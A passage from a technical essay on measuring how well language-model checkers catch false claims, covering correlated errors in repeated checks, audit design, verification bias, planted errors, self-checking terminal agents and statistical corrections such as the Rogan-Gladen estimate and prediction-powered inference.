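Checking each claim several times reduces misses only to the extent that the checks make different mistakes. If each check misses 40% of false claims and the checks are independent, five checks will all miss a given false claim with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if 30% of the false claims come from beliefs that mislead every check, the model will miss at least 30% however many times it checks.

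Repeating a check can also cause more true claims to be rejected. Suppose a single flag is enough to reject a claim, and each check wrongly flags 5% of true claims. A true claim then has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of passing five independent checks, so the system wrongly rejects 23% of true claims. Requiring a majority of the five checks to flag a claim avoids this, but does little to reduce the number of false claims that the checks miss.

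| Rule | Misses, if checks are independent | Misses, if 30 false claims always pass | False alarms, if checks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Five checks, one flag rejects | 1 | 30 | 204 |
| Five checks, majority decides | 32 | 32 | 1 |

In the middle column, the one-flag rule finds 10 more false claims than a single check but wrongly flags 159 more true ones, so flag precision falls from 57% to 26%. False alarms can also repeat across checks. If the model flags the same 45 true claims every time because it has learned something that contradicts them, every rule produces 45 false alarms.

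*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applies the one-flag rule to mathematical proofs and describes the same trade-off. Each extra run can add a flag but can't remove one, so misses fall and false alarms rise. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) varies what each check examines. The model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops checking a proof as soon as it finds an error, so three rounds take up to seven checks. A model that skims over a mistake in a long proof may notice it in a short passage, so the results of these checks are likely to be less dependent on one another than those of seven readings of the same text.

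Taking a majority vote over repeated checks has helped little in practice. Pandit and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judge each solution between 4 and 16 times with little reasoning, and the majority verdict was hardly better than a single check. Letting the model reason for longer in one check helped much more. Jin and colleagues tried nine votes per answer, and the majority still passed 76% of the wrong answers in the cases they could compare. However, they used a setting under which a model gives nearly the same output every time, so nine votes provided little more information than one.

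The best-known use of the one-flag rule is a system for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe how it works. A model writes a solution and tries to improve it. The same model, under different instructions, then acts as a verifier and lists errors and gaps. An optional review removes objections that are themselves mistaken, the model revises the solution, and the cycle starts again. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. (DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes repetition as far as 64 checks.)

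The system solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In an independent evaluation in which each model picked the best of its own 32 attempts, the highest score was 38.1%. The repeated checks and revisions evidently helped, but the result doesn't show how often the verifier misses errors, and Huang and Yang say they have no quantitative results on it. They report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it did miss. That holds when the verifier misses an error by chance, but an error it misses every time would pass all five checks. Only someone else's grading of the accepted solutions would reveal it.

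False alarms do less harm in this system than in many others. If the verifier objects to a correct step, the review may delete the objection, or the model may explain the step more fully, so the solution can still pass. A system that deletes every flagged claim from an article would lose the 204 true ones.

Checking and revising in a loop can also make answers worse. For five rounds, Jin and colleagues gave their models the checker's verdict and explanation and asked for a new answer. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had passed the check.

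### What each remedy makes independent

More checks help only to the extent that the cause of the original error doesn't also affect them. The common remedies remove different causes.

| Remedy | What no longer depends on the original answer | What the claim and the check can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | the wording and reasoning in view | all of the model's beliefs |
| Another model | the beliefs peculiar to one model | errors that many models have learned |
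| Outside evidence | the facts behind the verdict | the choice and reading of the source |
| Deterministic test | the result of the test | the choice of what to test |

A fresh context is a new conversation in which the checker doesn't see how the model arrived at its answer. It is easy to set up, but Jin and colleagues used one for every check behind their odds ratios, and the models still favoured their own errors. Having the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then comparing the two, helped little. On one dataset, adding this check for answers that had already passed lowered the miss rate from 72% to 65%.

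Asking the model a narrower question helped more. In *MirageCheck*, Jin and colleagues' method, the model answers the original question again. If the two answers differ, it identifies what in the image would decide between them, looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and then decides which answer the observation supports. On the same dataset, the miss rate fell to 40%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 15% to 31%. The method takes about nine calls to the model. For Gemini's count of small-boat arrivals, the narrower question would be whether the total of 14,526 includes any day in August. A model could answer that correctly even if it had made the original mistake.

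Another model has different beliefs, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, a task close to deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

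A standard formula shows why adding judges soon stops helping. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6, and no number of them is worth more than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) arrives at a similar figure for a real panel of ten, 3.51. It also found that changing the model helps somewhat. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

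Outside evidence matters most for factual claims, because it can contradict a belief that the model, and perhaps every other model, holds. But the evidence has to be relevant to the claim. In a small experiment with 40 medical images, Jin and colleagues asked five models to check claims about whether a marked area was in the left or right half of the image, or in the upper or lower half. The models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when told the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when told the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

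So these models often failed to reach the right verdict even when they had the deciding fact. A false belief can also affect which evidence a model finds. A model that treats Sydney as Australia's capital may search for "Australian capital Sydney" and accept a page that appears to support this.

A deterministic test is a fixed procedure, usually a small program, that always gives the same result for the same input. Repeating it adds nothing, and the model's error can't affect its result. But the model usually chooses what to test, and a program that only repeated Gemini's subtraction would pass the false small-boats figure. A program that checked whether the total still included any days after 30 June, once the July arrivals were subtracted, would find 1 August and flag it.

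## Measuring the checker separately from the claims

Suppose a developer gives a checker access to web search, and the pass rate rises from 89.5% to 93%. The checker may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more false claims, or the model may have made fewer mistakes. The developer can't tell which from the pass rate alone, and needs an audit in which reviewers independently establish which claims were true and compare their answers with the checker's verdicts.

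### Setting up an audit

The auditor first has to decide what counts as one claim. "Small-boat arrivals fell by 41% in the first half of 2026, to 12,210" contains two claims, and only the second is false. If the auditor counts the sentence as a single false claim, a checker that wrongly objects to the 41% gets credit for catching an error. The auditor also needs a fixed unit to calculate the false-alarm rate, which is the share of true claims that the checker wrongly objects to.

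Next, the auditor saves each claim exactly as it stood when the checker received it, because many systems correct an answer after the checker flags it. Suppose a checker flagged Gemini's 12,210 and the system replaced it with 11,884. A reviewer who saw only the corrected answer would find nothing wrong and record the flag as a false alarm. The saved claim also needs a date, because "Keir Starmer is prime minister" was true in June 2026 and false in August.

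The reference labels should come from people who haven't seen the checker's verdict, or from a test that doesn't depend on it. A reviewer who reads the checker's objection first may adopt its mistake. To prevent this, the auditor can hide the verdicts, mix passed and flagged claims in random order, and ask reviewers to find their own sources.

A reviewer should settle the label before opening the record of the check and judging whether the check was sound. That judgement needs its own column, as four possible checks of the small-boats figure show.

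| Claimed arrivals, January to June | What the checker did | Verdict | Verdict correct? | Check sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,210 (false) | looked up the official half-year total | flag | yes | yes |
| 12,210 (false) | compared it with the total for the year so far | flag | yes | no |
| 12,210 (false) | repeated Gemini's subtraction | pass | no | no |
| 11,884 (true) | consulted an official page with a misprint | flag | no | yes |

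If the auditor recorded only whether each verdict was correct, the first two checks would get the same score, even though a checker that compares a half-year figure with the total for the year so far would also flag the true figure of 11,884.

The audit also needs a count of claims that ended in "no verdict". Kim and colleagues disclose that 14 of their result files listed full coverage even though the checkers had left some references undecided. In the worst case, DeepSeek-R1 had no usable verdict on 180 of 831 references. Leaving out undecided references is safe only if they resemble the rest. In another test, with 448 references, technical failures left DeepSeek-R1 with no verdict on 151, including all 148 bad ones. The researchers could still calculate a false-alarm rate from the remaining verdicts, but not a detection rate.

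### Why reviewing the flags is not enough

Reviewing only the flags takes less work, but it doesn't measure the detection rate, because that rate's denominator includes the false claims that passed. In the example of 1,000 claims, reviewers who examine all 105 flags find 60 false claims and 45 true ones, so flag precision is 57%. They would get the same result whether the checker missed 20 false claims, making d 75%, or 240, making d 20%.

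Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer-screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

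If researchers count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which suggests about 50 cancers among all 400 patients with normal scans. Similarly, 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. The scan therefore catches about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Counting only biopsied patients also makes the false-alarm rate look too high, at 42% instead of 9%.

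Verification bias has been widespread in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### Estimating the misses from a sample

Begg and Greenes published this way of scaling up the biopsy results in 1983. *Verification bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, suggests giving the reference test to a random sample of participants and advises caution with statistical corrections. An audit of claims can use both methods by labelling a random sample of the passes and then weighting the result.

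Suppose reviewers in the example label all 105 flags and a random 200 of the 895 passes, and find that 9 of those 200 passes were wrong.

| Verdict | Claims | Labelled | False among those labelled | Estimated false in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 105 | 105 | 60 | 60 |
| Pass | 895 | 200 | 9 | 9 × 895/200 = 40.3 |

Each wrong pass in the sample represents about 4.5 in the full set, so the estimated detection rate is

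d = 60 / (60 + 40.3) ≈ 60%.

Without the weighting, the auditor would calculate 60/69, or 87%. The false-alarm rate would also be wrong, at 19% instead of 5%, because the audit includes every false alarm but fewer than a quarter of the correct passes.

The estimate of 40 misses is uncertain because it rests on only 9 wrong passes. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of passes that are wrong is 2.4% to 8.3%, which corresponds to 21 to 75 misses and a detection rate of 45% to 74%. The false-alarm rate for these 1,000 claims is much more certain, at 4.9% to 5.2%, because the reviewers saw all 45 false alarms. For new claims of the same kind, the range would be wider, at about 3.8% to 6.6%.

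Labelling 500 passes instead of 200 would narrow the range for d to about 50–70%. Labelling every flag narrows it only slightly. If reviewers instead labelled 305 claims drawn at random from all 1,000, the range would be about 42–75%, nearly as narrow as with every flag and 200 passes labelled, but they would have only about 32 flags from which to estimate flag precision. All these ranges assume that the errors are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if one bad source produced several false claims in the same answer.

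Cronin and Vickers warn that the correction becomes unstable when reviewers find very few misses. In their example, one missed cancer among the 40 biopsies gives a corrected detection rate of 87%, and two give 77%. They also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected rate of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that rate to 70%. Likewise, if reviewers found no wrong passes in the sample of 200, the auditor should report a detection rate of at least about 78%, not 100%.

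The calculation also depends on choosing the passes at random. De Groot and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that figures such as flag precision and pass reliability stay unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the reference test, but may be biased if doctors also consider other information about the patient. An auditor who picks the 200 most suspicious passes might find 25 wrong ones, and the same weighting would give 112 misses and a detection rate of 35%. Such a search is a good way to find errors to fix, but its results don't belong in the estimate.

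### Planted errors

Random sampling is slow when errors are rare. In the example, reviewers have to label about 22 passes for each miss they find. Planting errors and counting how many the checker flags takes less work, because the correct labels are known in advance.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker with planted errors and a human review of its flags. The checker, built on GPT-5, used one model to look for objective mistakes and a second to remove false alarms. It checked 2,500 papers from three leading AI conferences and journals and flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them in mathematics. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%.

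This review supports an estimate of flag precision, but only for papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, because the researchers drew the 60 from such papers. They also saw each objection before judging it, so their labels weren't independent of the checker's verdict. The review can't provide a detection rate, because it covered only what the checker had flagged, or a false-alarm rate, because nobody counted the correct statements in those papers.

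The researchers estimated the detection rate by planting 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, with six errors in each copy. They ran the checker three times on every copy, and it found 60% of the errors on average. With 90 errors, the 95% range is about 50–70%, and probably wider because the errors all come from five papers. The checker found 67% of the mathematical errors and 54% of the wrong cross-references. The 83.2% and the 60% come from different errors in different papers, so combining them requires assuming that the checker behaves the same way on both sets.

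Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the checker's count of mistakes is probably too low. If the flag precision holds for all the papers, the count is too low as long as the checker catches fewer than about 83% of the natural mistakes, because the mistakes it misses then outnumber its false alarms.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. If a researcher changes one number in a finished table, the total no longer adds up, which a checker can notice without knowing the subject. Natural mistakes in a published paper are ones that its authors and reviewers missed. Medical studies have a similar problem when they recruit patients and healthy people separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies often include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice.

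When a model checks its own claims, planted errors can also inflate the measured detection rate, because they may be more like slips, which contradict what the model believes, than like its false beliefs. In the example, the model caught 60 of the 70 slips, so planted errors of this kind would give a detection rate of 86%, well above the true rate of 60%.

But planted errors aren't always easier to catch. Kim and colleagues collected 108 fabricated or faulty references from real papers and found that these usually had several defects, such as a wrong title and a wrong venue. The references they made by altering genuine ones rarely had more than one defect. A checker that compares titles and venues has two chances to catch a reference if both are wrong, but only one if a single field was altered.

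Planted errors are most useful for comparing versions of a checker. If a new version catches far fewer errors from the same set, it has probably become worse at something. To estimate how many false claims get through in ordinary use, the developer still needs a sample of claims the checker passed in ordinary use.

### Ten agents checking their own work

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured self-checking on natural errors. A terminal agent is a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the results. The researchers ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark. Each claim to be checked was that a whole solution completed its task.

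An agent often changes its solution after checking it, so grading the final version doesn't show whether the first one was correct. The researchers therefore located the first complete solution in each recording and replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment. They then ran the benchmark's official grader on the result to get a reference label the agent had never seen. The replay produced a valid label in 98% of attempted cases.

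They then classified the agent's first round of checks by whether it exposed an error, exposed no error or gave no usable result. In one task, an agent running Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first proof was complete but wrong. The agent tried to compile it, got an error message, corrected the proof and then compiled it successfully. The researchers recorded a wrong first solution, a detected error and a correct final solution.

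The table gives Luo and colleagues' averages and the results for three of the ten agents.

| Measure | Average of ten | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solutions that were correct | 31.93% | 12.02% | 49.24% | 49.24% |
| Wrong first solutions detected (d) | 61.43% | 69.75% | 49.60% | 57.79% |
| Flag precision | 92.65% | 98.69% | 86.93% | 85.48% |
| Pass reliability | 51.52% | 29.75% | 64.21% | 67.32% |
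| Detected errors repaired | 49.36% | 23.65% | 75.46% | 71.21% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57.34% | 26.60% | 78.65% | 77.53% |

The agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions, although the surrounding software didn't tell them to. The researchers counted only checks that obtained outside evidence. Yet almost half of the solutions that passed these checks were wrong.

That pass reliability of 51.52% is far below the 95.5% in the example of 1,000 claims, mainly because 68% of the agents' first solutions were wrong, compared with 10% of the claims. The agents' detection rate is almost the same as the example's 60%, and their false-alarm rate is fairly low, at about 10%. If a checker with the agents' average d and f checked the 1,000 claims, its pass reliability would be about 95.5% and its flag precision about 41%.

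The detection rates also don't show that Qwen3.5-9B is a better checker than GPT-5.5. Each agent checked only its own solutions, and GPT-5.5's remaining errors may have been harder to find.

Agents did not always repair the errors they detected, and their repair rates varied more than their detection rates. Luo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's repair rate and its final accuracy. Some correlation is inevitable, because repaired solutions count towards final accuracy and a more capable model is likely to do well on both.

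Agents also fixed errors that their first checks hadn't exposed. About 51% of GPT-5.5's first solutions were wrong. Its first checks exposed errors in half of these, and it repaired three quarters of the errors exposed. Those repairs account for a gain of about 19 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by 29, so it evidently also improved many wrong solutions that had passed its first checks.

Three language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, read the recordings to find the first complete solution and classify the checks. They didn't see the grader's results. When at least two models gave identical answers, the researchers used that answer. For the other 4% of recordings, they used DeepSeek's.

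To calibrate the three judges, the researchers reviewed and corrected the annotations of 20 recordings by hand. Against these labels, DeepSeek was right 86.67% of the time, Kimi 83.33% and GLM 76.67%. Twenty recordings is a small sample, and people who correct existing annotations may leave some mistakes in place. The accuracy figures cover whether a complete solution existed, whether a check took place and what it showed, but not exactly when the solution became complete. All three judges agreed on that point in only 74% of recordings. GLM-5.2 was also one of the ten agents tested, although it couldn't determine a majority by itself.

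The judges had to record an error whenever the output of a check revealed one, even if the agent initially failed to notice it. The 61.43% is therefore the share of wrong solutions for which the agent's checks produced evidence of an error. Agents may have recognized a smaller share as wrong, and some apparent failures to repair an error may be failures to notice it.

Grading first solutions separately also showed the researchers where the gains in a training experiment came from, which final accuracy alone could not. They trained three smaller models on recordings in which a stronger model took over after the smaller one's first complete solution, checked it and repaired any errors. Final accuracy rose by 12.7 points on average. About 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the models did afterwards.

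### Did the checker find the real error?

An agent can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason, and the rejection would still count as a success in Luo and colleagues' detection rate. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with mathematical proofs. Experts with PhD-level training examined 888 proofs written by language models. For each invalid proof, they identified the first fatal error, meaning one that breaks the argument, and listed any recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation.

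The experts read every proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake. Suppose a proof has a harmless slip in step 2 and a fatal error in step 9. A checker that rejects the proof because of step 2 reaches the correct verdict without finding the fatal error. If the author fixed the slip, that checker might pass the proof.

Eleven models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, also compared every explanation, including its own, with the experts' notes. It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, which is plausible because comparing an explanation with the notes is easier than finding the error. The table shows four of Kong and colleagues' results converted to d and f.

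| Checker | d, counting the verdict only | d, counting the reasons as well | f, counting the verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

Across all eleven models, d fell by an average of 12.3 points when the reasons had to be right too. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, compared with about 8% of Claude's, though Claude rejected far fewer invalid proofs.

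The researchers attributed 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false alarms to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. A developer who knows this cause, and not just the false-alarm rate, could try to reduce the false alarms by telling the checker which omissions are acceptable.

The benchmark is less useful for judging whether a checker had good grounds for passing a proof. For most models, the score on valid proofs hardly changed when the grader took the models' explanations into account. A checker that correctly accepts a proof has no error to name, so it can give an acceptable explanation without having examined every step. Determining whether it examined them all requires a record of what it did.

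These rates also come from unusually difficult proofs. Kong and colleagues had a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge candidate proofs several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. A checker would probably do better on an ordinary sample. Intern-S2 was also one of the eleven models, so its low detection rate, 38.7%, may partly reflect that the proofs were selected because it was unsure about them.

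An audit of factual claims can score reasons in the same way if reviewers write down what is wrong with each false claim. For Gemini's small-boats figure, they would note that the total included 1 August, making it 326 too high. A checker that flagged the figure based on the official half-year total would get full credit, while one that flagged 12,210 as too low would get credit only for its verdict.

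### Errors in the reference labels

So far, the worked example has assumed that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly labeled 2% of the true claims among the 200 sampled passes as false, they would report about 13 wrong passes instead of 9. After weighting, the estimated number of misses would be 58, and the estimated detection rate would fall from 60% to 51%. A small error rate has a large effect here because the sample contains 191 correct passes and only 9 misses.

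Reviewers can also accept false claims, which makes the checker look better than it is. If they overlooked 3 of the 9 wrong passes, the estimate would be 27 misses and a detection rate of 69%. Reviewers are especially likely to overlook the claims that the checker missed if they consult the same faulty source as the checker or use a language model that makes the same errors.

Kim and colleagues found errors of the first kind in their own benchmark. An audit showed that 27 papers labelled as fabricated or faulty references in the main test set were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. Those flags had been counted as detections but were false alarms, so the mistaken labels had favoured Sonnet 4.6.

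Using a better method to label flags than to label passes creates another bias. A reviewer may open the original source for every flag but judge passes by whether they sound plausible. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving patients with positive results a better reference test than the rest makes the test being evaluated look better at both finding the sick and clearing the healthy. In one study it cites, of lung scans, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The researchers used another reference standard for the other 74.

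A second reviewer who can't see the first one's labels can catch some of these errors. This reviewer should label the 13 passes that the first reviewer called wrong and a random sample of the other 187. Rechecking only the 13 would repeat the mistake of auditing only the flags, because it could remove misses from the count but never add any. Mixing in a few planted errors would give a rough idea of how many false claims the reviewers overlook, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

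Some disagreements between reviewers come from an unclear definition. If a reference names a real paper but gives the wrong conference, one reviewer may call it fabricated and another inaccurate. Kim and colleagues found that counting flags on such references as false alarms changed which checker ranked first. The auditor therefore has to settle the definition before the reviewers start, and rescore every checker if it later changes.

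## Using the measured error rates

An audit gives a developer values for d and f, usually from a few hundred labelled claims. These values are most useful for unlabelled claims, where the checker's verdicts are the only evidence. The developer can use them to estimate how many of those claims are true and how strongly a single flag suggests an error, and to predict whether letting the model rewrite flagged claims will make its output more accurate.

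### How many claims are true?

The pass rate adds up the true claims and the false claims that pass:

p = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)(1 − d).

Collecting the terms in θ turns this into p = (1 − d) + θ(d − f). If every claim were false, the pass rate would be 1 − d, and each extra point of accuracy adds d − f points to it. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + d − 1) / (d − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example of 1,000 claims, it gives

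θ = (0.895 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.495 / 0.55 = 0.90.

The correction is only half a point here, but it matters more when the model's accuracy changes. If the checker passes 84% of next month's claims, the pass rate will have fallen by 5.5 points, but the estimated accuracy will have fallen by 10 points, to 0.44/0.55, or 80%.

The estimate is also much less certain than the pass rate makes it look. Suppose the developer measured d on 100 false claims and f on 100 true ones. Lee and colleagues, who recommend the estimate for models that judge other models' answers, give this approximate variance:

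Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² d(1 − d)/m₀ + θ² f(1 − f)/m₁] / (d − f)²

Here n is the number of claims with a verdict, m₀ the number of labelled false claims and m₁ the number of labelled true ones. The three terms in the square brackets differ greatly in size.

| Source of uncertainty | Value in the example | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 verdicts | 0.000094 | 18.7% |
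| Detection rate, from 100 false claims | 0.000024 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate, from 100 true claims | 0.000385 | 76.5% |

Dividing the total by 0.55² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the 95% margin is about ±8 points. A developer who assumed the checker was perfect would report ±2 points.

Errors in the false-alarm rate f affect the estimate of θ most, because that rate applies to the 90% of claims that are true. If the measured f is off by one point, the estimate moves by 0.9/0.55, or 1.6 points. The same error in d moves it by only 0.2 points. Collecting more verdicts hardly helps, since even a million would leave a margin of about ±7 points.

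Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten true and ten false claims, then using the results to divide the remaining effort. For the example's checker, their rule gives a ratio of about three true claims to every false one, which reduces the margin from ±8.0 to ±7.1 points. Because the simple formula is unreliable in small samples, they also give an interval calculated after adding a few imaginary results to each count. With 100 claims of each kind, that interval runs from about 83% to 100%.

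The reviewers could estimate θ more precisely by ignoring the checker and labelling 200 claims drawn at random from the model's output. The share of true claims would then estimate θ to within ±4.2 points, about half the margin of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than labels alone. For a checker with equal miss and false-alarm rates, both must be below about 15%, even with unlimited verdicts from the checker. None of the seven models they tested met their condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

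So the Rogan-Gladen estimate is a poor use of 200 new labels if the developer wants to know the accuracy of one batch of claims. It is more useful when the labels already exist, because the developer can measure d and f once and then estimate the accuracy of each month's claims from the pass rate alone, as long as d and f stay the same.

### When the correction fails

If d equals f, the checker flags true and false claims at the same rate. The pass rate then doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, and the formula divides by zero. A small difference is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies any measurement errors.

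*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) includes an example of such a checker, from a study in which two models judged answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B, d − f was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimated accuracy by about 11 points.

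The same judge had a d − f of 0.38 on biology answers by another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A developer who measured the rates on one model and reused them for the other would badly distort the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected figures ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. He recommends measuring d − f for each model before sharing one correction between them, so sharing a correction saves fewer labels than it otherwise would.

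If the developer in the example had used the 75% detection rate that the checker achieved on other models' false claims, the estimate would have been 0.645/0.70, or 92%, instead of 90%. The error is small because few claims are false. A change in f causes a larger error. If the checker wrongly flagged 10% of true claims on a new topic, the pass rate would fall to 85%, and a developer who still used 5% in the correction would estimate the model's accuracy at 82%.

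The rates can change even when the developer has changed nothing. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references with the same instructions in May and September 2026. Its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and its false-alarm rate from 7.2% to 15.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in the online service behind the model's name. If 90% of a batch of references were genuine, someone who applied the May rates to the September verdicts would estimate that only 77% were.

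An impossible result can reveal the problem. With f at 5%, the pass rate should not exceed 95% except by chance. A pass rate of 96% would give an estimated accuracy of 102%. The developer can cap the estimate at 100%, but should also measure f again.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, corrects the pass rate without estimating d and f. It compares the checker's pass rate with the true share in a labelled random sample, then subtracts the difference from the pass rate for the other claims. In 200 random claims from the example, 180 would be true, and the checker would pass 179 (171 true ones and 8 false ones). The checker's pass rate in this sample is half a point too low, so the method adds half a point to the 89.5% pass rate for the other claims, which gives 90%.

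Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one. The Rogan-Gladen method uses the labelled claims only to measure the checker's error rates, though a random sample of labelled claims is also evidence of how many claims are true.

The method also has a tuned version, which starts from the share of true claims in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to the verdicts:

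θ = (true share in sample) + λ × (p − pass rate in sample).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the verdicts, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts follow the truth, and is about 0.44 for the example's checker. The table shows the margins from Chen and colleagues' formulas if reviewers label 200 random claims and another 1,000 have only a verdict.

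| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |
| The 200 labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 points |

Even the best method improves only slightly on using the labels alone, because this checker misses 40% of false claims and nearly half of its flags are wrong. A third approach, maximum likelihood, finds the values of θ, d and f that best explain all the labels and verdicts together. For true-or-false claims, it is as precise as the tuned method in large samples.

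Prediction-powered inference needs labelled claims that resemble the unlabelled ones. If the developer used the 100 true and 100 false claims from the first calculation, the checker would pass 135 of them, or 67.5%, although only 50% are true. The method would therefore subtract 17.5 points and estimate the model's accuracy at 72%. It would also be wrong if the developer reused the earlier half-point correction the following month, when the pass rate fell to 84%. The result would be 84.5%, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate would correctly give 80%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations where the labelled claims had a higher or lower share of true claims than the ones under study.

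The tuned method is therefore better when fresh labels from a random sample are available. If the labels are old and the model's accuracy has since changed, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate works, provided the checker's error rates on true and false claims have not changed.

With very few labels, the measured rates may be so inaccurate that all of these methods give erratic results. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use maximum likelihood but keep d and f within ranges that the labelled claims make plausible. They accept a biased estimate when the true rates lie outside those ranges in return for less random variation. The mean squared error, which includes both bias and random variation, fell by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods. It fell by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and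 estimated the rates for each group.

### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

With one checker and no labels, the pass rate gives one equation with three unknowns (accuracy, d and f). If the developer knows only that d is between 50% and 75% and f is at most 10%, a pass rate of 89.5% is consistent with any accuracy from 79% to 99%.

Several checkers provide more information than one because we can measure how often they agree and disagree. Three checkers can produce eight combinations of passes and flags, and the shares of these combinations give seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for θ and each checker's d and f. Dawid and Skene published a general method for this in 1979, for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough if both are applied to two groups with different rates of disease. For claims,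 the groups might be history and sport. Each group gives three numbers, and the six together determine the accuracy in each group and the two checkers' four error rates.

Both methods normally assume that the checkers err independently. Hui and Walter's method also requires each checker to have the same d and f in both groups. Finally, the user has to assume that the checkers do better than chance. Otherwise the data would fit equally well with the true and false claims swapped.

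The independence assumption seldom holds for language models. Suppose three checks in the example share the model's 30 false beliefs but make their other errors independently. All three pass those 30 claims, so the method treats them as true. It would estimate that about 93% of claims are true and that each check detects 86% of the false ones, when the real figures are 90% and 60%.

The verdicts alone would not reveal the mistake, because the method uses all seven numbers to calculate its seven estimates, which leaves none to test them. Reviewers could detect it by labelling 100 of the claims that passed all three checks. On average, they would find about four false claims, whereas the method would predict almost none.

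### What one flag is worth

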